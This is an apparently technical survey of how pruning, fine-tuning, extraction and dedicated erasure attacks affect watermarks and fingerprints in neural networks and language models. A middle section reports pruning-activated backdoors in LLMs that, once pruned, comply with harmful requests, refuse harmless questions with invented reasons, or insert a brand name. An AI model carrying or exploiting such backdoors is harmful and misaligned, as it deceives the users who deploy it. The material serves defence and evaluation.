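A thief can often remove half of a language model's individual weights and still have a usable model. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B to 50% sparsity with the method described in *F-WANDA* (2026) gave a perplexity of 6.85 on the WikiText-2 collection, compared with about 5.5 for the unpruned model. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that, with simpler methods, LLaMA-2-13B deteriorates sharply only beyond 60% sparsity.

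An intrinsic fingerprint can survive pruning that removes 50% of a model's parameters. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside two models, and it still identified LLaMA-2-7B after this much pruning. The tests covered Wanda, two methods that make layers narrower, and one that removes whole layers.

Trained fingerprints look much more vulnerable. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) gives success rates for four ways of embedding a fingerprint in Qwen3.5-9B, followed by magnitude pruning of single weights:

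| Embedding method | Before pruning | 30% sparsity | 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49.24% | 37.12% | 6.82% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.70% | 35.34% | 7.72% |
| PREE | 90.15% | 48.48% | 6.82% |
| FPEdit | 94.70% | 59.85% | 8.33% |

If Qwen3.5-9B tolerates pruning about as well as LLaMA-2-13B, a thief could bring these fingerprints below 9% and still have a useful model. This would be the clearest case of untargeted pruning weakening trained fingerprints without making the model useless. But the comparison is between different models, and measuring the pruned Qwen model's perplexity would be more convincing.

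Even these low rates may be enough to support an ownership claim. Most of the percentages are consistent with a set of 132 prompts. If that was the number used, 6.82% means nine correct replies, which would be strong evidence if unrelated models almost never give the same replies.

Another common way to remove half of the weights is 2:4 sparsity, which sets two weights in every group of four to zero. Graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD can use this pattern to run the model faster. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that the strict limit of two per group causes a noticeable loss of accuracy unless the developer retrains the model substantially.

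Published fingerprint tests rarely cover this pattern separately, but its effect on the weights is easy to estimate. If the weights are normally distributed, removing the smaller two of every four removes about 13% of the sum of their squares, compared with 7% for removing the smallest half overall. The cosine with the original weights would still be about 0.93. The matrices also keep their shape, so PCS should still recognise the model, and SELF and AttnDiff probably would too. Trained fingerprints are harder to predict, especially if the thief retrains the model after pruning.

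### Retraining, model size and false positives

The LLM-Pruner experiments measured fingerprints without retraining the pruned models, but a thief would probably retrain them to recover quality. Fine-tuning an unpruned LLaMA-2-7B on about 6,000 ShareGPT conversations reduced HashChain's success rate to 0% but left CTCC's at 90.5% and EverTracer's at 76%. A thief who retrained a pruned model this way would therefore probably erase HashChain. Neither paper tests its fingerprint against the dedicated erasure method in *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

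Tests of the intrinsic methods are closer to what a thief would do, because they include pruned models that developers trained further. But most of the evidence in this section, for both trained and intrinsic fingerprints, comes from LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and smaller models derived from it. The agreement between papers is therefore weak evidence about much larger models or other architectures. The Qwen3.5-9B results are a useful exception, and they are the least favourable to the owner.

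The intrinsic methods also differ in how well they avoid false accusations. Zhang and colleagues chose SELF's threshold of 24 after seeing its results, and it gave the highest accuracy on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families. The smallest pruned model scored 23.25 and would fail a threshold of 23. The closest unrelated model to LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B, scored 34.53, which still leaves a reasonable gap.

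On LeafBench, which includes changes besides pruning, SELF had an AUC of 0.986 and HuRef's other score, ICS, had an AUC of 0.987. But with false positives limited to 1%, SELF found 97.9% of the related models and ICS found only 88.8%. These AUCs come from comparing whole models, unlike EverTracer's.

AttnDiff's results also depend heavily on the threshold. In a test with 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 caught every related model, but its precision of 81.82% implies that it also flagged eight unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed eight related ones. Every pruned model in the table above would still be caught at 0.90. But with only 33 unrelated models in the test, flagging none of them is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%.

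## Can pruning switch a hidden behaviour on?

Yes, someone who controls a model's training can make its behaviour depend on whether, and how much, a later user prunes it. An owner can use this to make the model perform well only at one level of sparsity, and an attacker can publish a model that behaves well until a user prunes it.

In an ordinary network, the effects of small weights partly cancel, but training can make them add up. Suppose 40 small weights each lower the score of an unwanted answer by 0.1, while a few large weights together raise it by 3. The total is −1, so the network does not give the answer. If pruning removes the 40 small weights, the score rises to 3 and the network gives the answer.

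### Tying accuracy to a sparsity

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, use this effect to build a lock whose key is the model's sparsity. Some AI chips compute faster with sparse matrices and others do not, so a model that works at only one sparsity runs efficiently on only some chips.

To create the lock, the owner fine-tunes a trained network to minimise

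L(network at sparsity *p*₁) + λ(ε − L(network at sparsity *p*₂))².

L is the usual loss on correctly labelled data, *p*₁ is the authorised sparsity and *p*₂ the unauthorised one. The first term rewards accuracy at *p*₁. The second is smallest when the loss at *p*₂ equals the target ε, which Clifford and colleagues set to 5. At that loss, the network typically gives the right class a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

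In their accuracy tests, the authorised model was unpruned, and magnitude pruning produced the unauthorised versions. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, including two harder tasks, CIFAR-100 and Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower). The last column gives the accuracy loss the same pruning caused in a network without the lock.

| Dataset | Unauthorised sparsity | Locked network, unpruned | Points lost when pruned | Points lost without the lock |
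|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92% | 81 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 93% | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 94% | 84 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 69% | 63 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 78% | 77 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 78% | 77 | 7 |
| Flowers102 | 5% | 76% | 74 | 0 |
| Flowers102 | 25% | 86% | 84 | 1 |
| Flowers102 | 50% | 86% | 84 | 10 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning reduces the locked network's accuracy to about chance. The lock causes nearly all of this drop, since an ordinary ResNet-50 loses little accuracy when a quarter of its weights are pruned. But when Clifford and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on grammatical judgement, 50% pruning lowered its score by 53 points with or without the lock.

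Locking at 5% lowered even the authorised accuracy, by 9 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Flowers102. The smallest 5% of weights normally contribute almost nothing, so training has to make them matter before removing them can do harm. Clifford and colleagues saw signs of this in a vision transformer, where locking at low sparsities enlarged the weights that pruning would remove, but locking at higher sparsities hardly did. The transformer lost no accuracy when locked at 5%, which they attribute to its size, because 5% of a larger model is many more weights.

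The damage was concentrated around the sparsity the owner had chosen. A network locked at 25% might therefore work again at a higher sparsity, so one bad result does not rule out heavier pruning. An owner who does not know what sparsity a thief will use can lock at 5%. Clifford and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 this spoiled the ResNets at every sparsity high enough to make them run faster.

### What the lock costs a thief

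A thief who copies one of these locked networks can run it unpruned, at full accuracy. The lock only prevents the thief from pruning the network to fit a smaller or cheaper device.

An owner could reverse the arrangement and make a sparse version the authorised one. A thief with the unpruned file could easily find the right sparsity by testing every level from 0% to 95% in steps of five points, which takes 20 tests on a few labelled images. If the thief had no chip that benefits from sparsity, they would have to store the zeros and multiply by them on an ordinary chip.

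Clifford and colleagues measured how much this imitation slows computation on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. One matrix multiplication took 1.14 milliseconds instead of 0.43, or 2.65 times as long. The language model OPT-2.7B took 1.9 times as long to process a batch of prompts. A thief who has saved the cost of training could easily accept the slowdown.

The true penalty for a thief without a sparse chip may also be lower. The timing tests used a sparsity of 99.5%, a level at which none of the accuracy tests shows a useful model. At 50%, a sparse chip has far less work to skip, so a thief without one would probably lose less. The imitation also reapplied the pruning pattern during every calculation, which a thief could avoid by setting the weights to zero once and saving the file.

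A thief who needs a pruned model can try to repair the locked one. Retraining for about five passes through the data restored most of the accuracy of ResNets locked at 50% on CIFAR-100. Those locked at 5% or 25% remained less accurate than ordinary networks pruned by the same amount. Adding random noise to the weights, which needs no training data, recovered much of the accuracy in some cases and almost none in others. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker could get around any of their locks with enough effort.

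The method may be more useful for protecting a watermark. If a network fails at 5% sparsity, far below the level needed to erase most watermarks, a thief can't prune the mark away and still have a working model. The experiments did not include a watermark, and the thief could still try adding noise or retraining before pruning.

### A model that misbehaves after pruning

A behaviour that depends on sparsity can also harm the person who prunes the model. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) introduced backdoors that stay inactive in the uncompressed model and start working after pruning or quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits). The backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time in most settings, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Two detection methods were unlikely to find them before compression.

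*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to large language models. The attacker puts the unwanted behaviour in weights that pruning is likely to keep, and masks it with weights that pruning is likely to remove. The attacker does not need to know which pruning method the user will choose, because the common methods tend to remove many of the same weights.

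They tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B with three hidden behaviours. In the "jailbreak" case, the pruned model complies with harmful requests. In "over-refusal", it declines harmless questions and invents a reason. In "content injection", it includes the word "McDonald's" in its answers. They pruned the models with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, all of which users can apply through vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

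The table gives the lowest and highest rates of each behaviour among the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models:

| Pruning | Jailbreak | Over-refusal | Content injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0–9.3% | 0.5–2.1% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 92.3–95.7% | 92.7–95.5% | 61.5–94.3% |
| Wanda, 20% | 91.7–93.3% | 91.1–93.7% | 27.3–75.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0% | 97.2–98.4% | 96.6–99.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–76.7% | 63.2–96.3% | 62.5–83.5% |
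| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7% | 51.3–78.8% | 9.1–24.9% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3% | 67.8–98.7% | 34.0–62.1% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7% | 21.4–47.9% | 4.7–34.7% |

SparseGPT activates the behaviour less reliably, probably because it adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the output of the unpruned model, which behaves well. These adjustments may rebuild part of the mask. Egashira and colleagues left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it ruins even untampered models. This pruning lowered the original Qwen model's average score on five standard tests from 71.2 to 24.6.

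Before pruning, the tampered models in the table scored within three points of the originals on those tests. Some looked safer than the originals. The original Llama model complied with 7.3% of harmful requests and the tampered one with 2.0%, so a user comparing the two before pruning would have had a reason to choose the tampered one.

Pruning weakened refusals somewhat even without tampering. Wanda's 2:4 pruning raised the original Llama model's compliance rate from 7.3% to 29.3%. The same pruning brought the tampered model to 63.7%, so somewhat less than half of that could come from ordinary pruning damage. The difference is much clearer at 20% sparsity, where the original model complied 6.7% of the time after Wanda pruning and the tampered model complied 93.3% of the time.

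### Defences after the download

Egashira and colleagues tried several defences against the jailbreak version, and each worked only under certain conditions. When the sample texts that guide Wanda and SparseGPT showed a model refusing harmful requests, jailbreak rates after pruning with SparseGPT to 50% sparsity fell below 4%, and the average test score fell by 3.6 points. With Wanda, jailbreak rates stayed above 86%. This is probably because SparseGPT also uses the samples to adjust the remaining weights.

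Another defence puts the masking weights back after pruning. When the researchers restored exactly the right ones, the rate fell to 14% or less in every case. A user would not know which weights those were and would have to guess from the tampered model alone. When the researchers restored the most likely weights identified this way, the rates ranged from 3.3% to 75.3%.

Fine-tuning the pruned Qwen model on general instructions improved its test scores but did not remove the behaviour. Adding examples of refusals brought the jailbreak rate close to zero within five training steps, but this fix requires the user to know which behaviour to correct. Quantising the pruned model changed the rates only modestly.

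These results cover the removal of individual weights. Egashira and colleagues did not test structured pruning, which would not separate large weights from small ones in the same way.

### How far can the weights move before an answer changes?

A mathematical limit on the effect of pruning would be useful here, especially one that holds even for a model somebody has tampered with. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, derive two results of this kind. The first gives the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output. Suppose a single image reaches the layer as a vector *z*, and the layer's output has to move by *d*. The smallest change to the weight matrix is

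Δ*W* = *dz*ᵀ/‖*z*‖², which has size ‖*d*‖/‖*z*‖.

In the last layer, the smallest change that closes a margin of 2.55 lowers the winning score by 1.275 and raises its rival by the same amount, so ‖*d*‖ is about 1.80. If *z* has length 10, the weights have to change by about 0.18. A stronger input needs a smaller weight change because the input multiplies that change. The formula requires that the later layers can be inverted near their current values, which many real networks allow only approximately.

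The second result covers changes to any number of layers. An answer with margin γ can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · *L* · ‖Δθ‖,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the total weight change and *L* is the most that the scores can move per unit of change. For pruning without further adjustment, ‖Δθ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of the removed weights, the same quantity that governs damage to Uchida's white-box mark. The inequality makes no assumption about what the removed weights do, so it also covers small weights that somebody has trained to mask a behaviour.

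This calculation underlies the earlier ResNet-18 example, in which the answer for one image was safe at 10% sparsity and changed at 17%. The weights move much more at 17% than at 10%, although the two sparsities are close. With a margin of 2.55 and an *L* of about 564, the answer is guaranteed not to change as long as the weights move by less than 0.0032. It stayed the same after a change of 0.0726 at 16% sparsity and flipped at 0.0914, so the guarantee was more than 20 times stricter than necessary.

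It is also not a complete guarantee in practice, because Evans and Tanner estimated *L* from the network's sensitivity at its original weights, and the network could become more sensitive as the weights change. A strict limit would need a value of *L* that holds at every point along the way.

### Backdoors at different sparsities

The ResNet-18 in that example carried a backdoor that pruning activates. Evans and Tanner trained several image classifiers this way, with a small white square as the trigger. Before pruning, each network was meant to classify images with the square correctly. After pruning, it was meant to put them all in one chosen class. They also tested two language models, RoBERTa and Phi-2, on questions about a text, with a trigger word in the question. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

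| Model and data | Unpruned | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 12.2% | – | 91.6% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.1% | – | 41.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | – | 14.0% | 15.6% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.7% | – | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| RoBERTa, questions | 1.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | – | – |
| Phi-2, questions | 32.0% | – | – | 99.5% | – |

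The unpruned rates on CIFAR-10 are only slightly above 10%, the share of images that belong to the chosen class. The 41.3% for ResNet-18 is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor was probably almost fully active in some runs and inactive in others.

MobileNetV2 would pass a test at 20% sparsity and fail one at 50%. Its accuracy on ordinary images falls only from 92.6% to 91.9%, which is too little to serve as a warning. Evans and Tanner suggest that this architecture has many small weights that matter little, so light pruning leaves the important connections intact.

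They also suggest that language models react to lighter pruning because they spread information more widely. Their experiments are weak evidence for this. They trained RoBERTa's backdoor to appear at 5% and 10% sparsity and the image classifiers' backdoors to appear at 10%, 20% and 50%, so RoBERTa's low threshold may reflect that choice.

The backdoor in Phi-2 is easier to detect. Pruning 20% of the model's weights lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%, while a comparison model with an always-active backdoor lost only 2.5 points. Phi-2's trigger also worked in 32% of cases before any pruning.

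An owner could use such a response as a trigger-based watermark that appears only in pruned copies. A thief who pruned the model to erase an ordinary watermark would activate this second one. The high rates at 50% sparsity suggest the second watermark could survive fairly heavy pruning, but Evans and Tanner studied the response only as an attack.

### Testing the pruned model

A user who prunes a downloaded model to remove a possible backdoor may therefore activate another. The risk applies most directly to magnitude pruning and related methods. Fine-Pruning deletes inactive neurons instead of small weights, and these experiments do not show whether it would have the same effect.

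*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* recommends testing a model after compression, in the form in which it will run. The test would have to use the same pruning method as the deployed model, as well as the same sparsity, because results can differ widely between methods. At 20% sparsity, the tampered Llama model complied with 22.0% of harmful requests after SparseGPT and 93.3% after Wanda. For these two methods, the test would preferably use the same sample texts too. Any later fine-tuning or quantisation changes the weights again, so the model would need another test.

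Even a test of the final model can find only behaviour that the test inputs bring out. A few ordinary conversations would reveal over-refusal or a repeated brand name. To find a backdoor with a secret trigger, the tester would have to use the trigger by chance or reconstruct it, even if they had matched the sparsity carefully.

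## How does pruning compare with other ways of removing a protection?

Few attacks on a watermark take less compute than pruning, but several remove more watermarks and damage the network less. The most effective either train a new network on the old one's outputs, or reconstruct something like the trigger set from the weights and train the network to give different outputs for it. A watermark can therefore survive any reasonable amount of pruning and still offer little protection.

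### Eleven watermarks on two datasets

In *SoK*, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including those of Uchida, Adi, Zhang and Jia. Some attacks altered the input images, for example by blurring them. Others modified the stolen network or trained a new network on its outputs (model extraction). An attack succeeded if it removed the watermark without lowering accuracy by more than five points.

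Owner and attacker could each choose among several settings, such as the strength of the embedding or the sparsity. Lukas and colleagues chose these settings as in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's payoff is the accuracy of the stolen model if the attack succeeds, and zero if it fails. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Attack setting 1 | Attack setting 2 |
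|---|---|---|
| Owner's setting A | 93% | 0 |
| Owner's setting B | 0 | 90% |

The attacker can get 93% against setting A and 90% against setting B, so the owner picks B. A scheme is robust only if at least one row is all zeros. None of the eleven schemes met this standard on either dataset.

The calculation favours the attacker because it assumes the attacker knows in advance which attacks remove the watermark, and a real thief does not. It shows that a successful attack exists for every scheme, but a thief might still have to guess which attack will work.

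Lukas (2024), in *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, reprints the results for a selection of attacks. The number of schemes that each one removed was:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the input images | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Unlearning a trigger rebuilt with Neural Cleanse | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Reordering neurons | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Regularisation, then fine-tuning | 5 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
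| Weight shifting | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Training a copy from scratch | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Training a copy with a different architecture | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Transfer learning | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the regularisation attack. The attack penalises large weights so heavily that the weights move far from their original values, and then fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy.

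No single published attack removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets, but transfer learning combined with label smoothing did. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning alone removed all eleven on CIFAR-10, but their table shows that one scheme, DAWN, survived it.

The table omits their random weight pruning, which covered sparsities from 10% to 95%, but two of their other findings partly show how well it worked. Weight shifting was the only modification attack that removed Uchida's watermark, so weight pruning and Fine-Pruning both failed to remove it. Jia's entangled watermark survived every modification on ImageNet, including both kinds of pruning.

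The effect of pruning on the remaining schemes is unclear. Lukas and colleagues report that some modification removed Zhang's noise watermark on CIFAR-10, but none of the modifications in the table did. The same is true of four watermarks on ImageNet. Pruning may have removed some of these watermarks, but so may ordinary fine-tuning or other attacks missing from the table.

### Training a copy

In model extraction, the attacker sends unlabelled images to the watermarked model, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a new network to reproduce them. The new network has its own weights, so a mark in the old weights isn't copied directly. The new network learns the response to trigger images only if the probabilities returned for ordinary images contain enough information about it.

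Transfer learning saves work by starting from a public network already trained on other images. Lukas and colleagues used a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a large photo collection, and trained it further for five passes through the data. Label smoothing mixes each target answer with equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and a 30% share for the equal probabilities, a target of 100% for one class becomes 73% for that class and 3% for each of the others.

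Computation is a small obstacle for the attacker. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost $43 at the cloud prices of the time, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. Data is a much larger obstacle. A successful attack on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 images from the same kind of source. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed about 5,000 images and training from scratch needed about 20,000.

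Extraction does not help against a lock, because a copy trained on the answers given without the key learns the wrong answers.

### Weight shifting

Lukas and colleagues designed weight shifting against marks that, like Uchida's, depend on the average of a layer's filters. The attacker subtracts a multiple of that average from every filter, sometimes adds random noise, and then fine-tunes the network. Without the noise, each filter *F*ᵢ becomes

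*F*ᵢ′ = *F*ᵢ − λ*w*, where *w* is the average filter.

The new average is (1 − λ)*w*. On ImageNet, the attack used λ = 1.3 and no noise, so the average became −0.3*w*. This reverses the sign of each of the owner's sums Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ, which flips every bit of the message. In the earlier example with six weights, a sum of 1.33 would become −0.40.

Removing small weights leaves most of each sum intact, while weight shifting reverses its sign. The attacker does not need to know the secret matrix *X* or the location of the mark, because the attack can shift every convolutional layer. Shifting probably reduces accuracy only slightly, because filters that detect different patterns partly cancel when averaged, so their average *w* is small compared with a typical filter.

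An owner could detect a simple shift by also testing for inverted messages, provided the bits stayed inverted after fine-tuning, because a message with all 100 bits wrong is as unlikely by chance as one with all 100 right. The attacker could respond by setting λ to 1, which removes the average and leaves the bits to chance.

### Rewriting a network without changing its answers

Some changes to the weights don't affect a network's answers. Suppose two hidden neurons output 3 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 5. The result is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the neurons, along with the weights attached to them, gives 1 × 5 + 3 × 2, which is also 11. But if the owner reads a bit from the sign of the first output minus the second, the swap changes the difference from 2 to −2 and flips the bit.

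Reordering neurons this way needs no data and almost no computation, and it does not reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Lukas and colleagues, it removed DeepSigns on both datasets but no other watermark. An owner who kept the original network could probably undo the reordering by matching neurons that respond similarly to the same images.

Uchida's watermark survived partly because it was in the first layer. The marked layers had 432 weights on CIFAR-10 and 9,408 on ImageNet, which match the sizes of the two networks' first layers. A first layer takes its inputs from the image's three colours, and reordering hidden neurons does not change the order of the colours. In a later layer, reordering the previous layer's neurons would also scramble the entries of *w*.

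Rewriting a network's weights can also change the effect of pruning. In many networks, a neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged but changes which weights are smallest. Magnitude pruning could therefore damage a watermark in the rewritten network that survives the same pruning in the original.

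In *DeepEclipse*, Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues (2024) also attack white-box marks by altering the network. They report breaking the marks while keeping accuracy close to the original model's.

### Recovering the secret inputs

*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacks trigger-based watermarks using what the network has memorised. It searches for images that the network assigns strongly to each class. These images have features of both the ordinary data and the hidden triggers. It then fine-tunes the network to give the trigger-like images different labels.

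To protect accuracy, the full version first checks whether all triggers seem to share one assigned class. It also separates recovered images that resemble ordinary ones from those that probably reflect the watermark. When the triggers share a class, the ordinary-looking images can replace real data during fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues tested ten watermarks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They rescaled each watermark's score so that its decision threshold became 50%, so a score just below 50% can mean that the network recognises far fewer than half the triggers. With the 15% threshold that Lukas and colleagues calculated for Adi's scheme, for example, a rescaled score of 49% means that the network recognises about 13% of them.

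An attack succeeded if the score fell below 50% and the network kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. That is a looser limit than five percentage points, because 90% of 94% is less than 85%. The table counts successes under both limits, using the published averages:

| Attack | Data available | Kept 90% of accuracy | Lost at most five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | None | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
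| Fine-Pruning | 1,000 labelled images | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning, high learning rate | 1,000 labelled images | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Regularisation | 1,000 labelled images | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Laundering | 1,000 labelled images | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Neural Dehydration | 1,000 labelled images | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Neural Dehydration | 2,000 unlabelled images from another dataset | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
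| Neural Dehydration | None | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Lu and colleagues count nine successes with images from another dataset, but one of those networks kept only 89.9% of its accuracy. Even under the stricter limit, Neural Dehydration removed far more watermarks than pruning did. It also did much better than extraction when data was scarce, as extraction with 2% of the training images produced copies with less than 50% accuracy.

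The magnitude-pruning results include only one point per watermark. Pruning removed the noise watermark and left the network with 90.7% accuracy. It clearly failed against Zhang's watermark with added content, where the watermark score was still 78.2% after accuracy had dropped to 81.5%. For two other watermarks, the score and the accuracy were both below their limits, and a single point can't show whether milder pruning would have done better.

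The entangled watermark, the fifth case, still scored 100% after pruning, and accuracy was 92.2%, so heavier pruning might have removed it. Neural Dehydration removed it without any data and left an accuracy of 90.7%.

### Data, computation and access

The main attacks need very different resources:

| Attack | Access | Data in these tests | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Weights | None, apart from images to measure accuracy | Almost none |
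| Reordering neurons | Weights | None | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 1,000 images to a third of the training set | Less than training a copy |
| Neural Dehydration | Weights | None to 2,000 images | A search for images in each class, then ten passes of fine-tuning |
| Transfer learning | Queries and a public network | 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, 500,000 for ImageNet | Roughly 25% to 40% of full training |
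| Training a copy from scratch | Queries | 20,000 images for CIFAR-10, 500,000 for ImageNet | About as much as the original training |

An attacker who can only query a model has to use extraction. Lukas and colleagues tested extraction on the assumption that the service returned a probability for every class, and an owner could make it harder by returning less information. An attacker who has the weights can use any attack in the table, so the fact that pruning needs few resources is an advantage mainly when data is scarce or the watermark is weak.

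### Erasing fingerprints from language models

*MEraser* (2025) removes trigger-based fingerprints from language models by breaking the link between the secret prompt and its reply. Zhang and colleagues take conversations from a public dataset, shuffle the answers so they no longer match the questions, and fine-tune the model on 300 mismatched pairs. They then repair the model with 600 correctly matched pairs. The attacker does not need to know the prompt or the reply.

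They tested Instructional Fingerprinting (IF), HashChain and UTF, which uses word pieces that the model rarely saw in training, in three models of about seven billion parameters. The fingerprint success rate fell from 100% to 0% in all nine cases, and it was already at 0% after the mismatched pairs. The table gives perplexity before the attack and after the repair:

| Fingerprint | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | AmberChat-7B |
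|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 4.80 → 7.31 | 4.09 → 6.87 | 4.26 → 9.10 |
| UTF | 9.31 → 4.48 | 5.01 → 4.12 | 7.62 → 5.01 |
| HashChain | 6.71 → 4.65 | 5.11 → 4.00 | 9.10 → 4.91 |

Perplexity fell for UTF and HashChain, perhaps because embedding these fingerprints had damaged the models and the repair undid some of that damage. For IF, perplexity rose by 52% to 114%, so that fingerprint was as easy to erase, but erasing it harmed the model more.

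By contrast, pruning LLaMA-2-7B to 20% sparsity with LLM-Pruner raised perplexity and did not fully remove HashChain's replies.

An attacker can also train a correction once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues train a LoRA correction on a base model without a fingerprint, then merge it into fingerprinted versions of the same model. The method targets replies that a model was trained to give as its fingerprint, so there is no reason to expect it to remove intrinsic fingerprints such as SELF too.

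### Training against nearby models

Owners can prepare for attacks on the weights during training. Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, start from the observation that many networks with weights close to those of a watermarked network have lost the watermark. They search for such networks during training and teach them the trigger response again. In simplified form, the owner minimises

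L(ordinary images; θ) + α max L(trigger images; θ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖.

Here θ is the weight vector, δ is the change that harms the watermark most, and α sets how much the watermark counts. The length of δ can be at most a fraction ε of the length of θ. This is a minimax problem, because the owner minimises the loss under the worst change an attacker could make.

The limit ε determines how much pruning the training covers. If the weights are normally distributed, an ε of 10% covers magnitude pruning up to a sparsity of about 27%. Covering 50% sparsity would require an ε of about 27%, and covering 80% sparsity would require an ε of 59%.

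Pruning is rarely the most harmful change of its size, so the watermark may well survive beyond these limits. But it is not guaranteed to survive even within them, because the search for the worst change during training is only approximate. An attack that fine-tunes a network for several passes can also move the weights further than the owner planned for. None of the ten watermarks in *Neural Dehydration* was trained this way, so the success of the paper's attack does not show whether the defence works.

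One of the other defences that Lu and colleagues tested adds 200 extra trigger images with a shared label to Adi's randomly labelled ones, so that the attack targets the wrong class. Adi's watermark then kept a rescaled score of 95.9%, but the network's accuracy before the attack was 89.4%, compared with 93.9% without the extra images. An attacker who suspected this defence could treat every class as suspect instead of searching for a shared class.

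A second defence adds noise during training to limit what the network memorises about any one image. With the mildest noise tested, Adi's watermark still scored 57.4% after the attack, just above the threshold. The noise had lowered the network's accuracy to 77.8% before any attack, so most owners would probably consider the loss of accuracy too great.

### What a claim of robustness to pruning should report

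Failing a pruning test is more informative than passing one. If light pruning erases a watermark, almost anyone with the model file can remove it. Uchida's mark, the entangled watermark and HashChain all withstood some pruning, but other attacks removed them, so passing rules out only one of the easiest attacks.

Even to show only that a watermark survives pruning, a test must measure the network's accuracy and the watermark's score at every sparsity until one of them fails. Yao and colleagues report both measurements for two networks on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, and detection stays near 100% while accuracy falls. The original test of Uchida's watermark doesn't report accuracy after pruning, and *ComMark* compares methods only at 90% sparsity.

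The test should also cover more than one way of scoring the units to remove, because one malicious backdoor largely survived Fine-Pruning but not adversarial neuron pruning. Sun and colleagues base their claim of robustness to pruning on the magnitude method alone, as do AprilPyone and Kiya. At least one attacker in the test should know how the scheme works and lack only the owner's secret. In a study of 55 classifiers, Lee and colleagues found that such attackers broke schemes that had looked robust.

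Most thieves would fine-tune a network after pruning it, so testers should do the same and include fine-tuning without pruning for comparison. Testers should also state how much data the attacker had, because fine-tuning on a full training set can make an attack look much stronger than it would be with a thousand images.

The decision threshold needs a justification and a false-positive rate. The 80% match that Chen and colleagues required in 2018 was too strict. A 5% false-positive rate is too lenient, because an owner who checked 100 unrelated models would wrongly accuse the developers of about five.

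Average accuracy can also hide damage. Lukas and colleagues noticed that embedding some watermarks made a network forget an entire class, which lowers overall accuracy on ImageNet by only about 0.1%. They recommend reporting accuracy for each class when embedding a watermark, and the advice applies to a pruned copy too, since pruning could do the same damage. Lukas and colleagues also recommend testing on both a small dataset and one with large images and many classes, because robustness on CIFAR-10 did not imply robustness on ImageNet, or vice versa.

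A shared procedure would make results easier to compare. MPAI, a standards organisation, has one for neural network watermarks, linked to IEEE 3304-2023. An example evaluation applies pruning, quantisation and random noise to a watermarked ResNet8, a small image classifier. All three are useful minimum tests, but none uses knowledge of how the watermark works.
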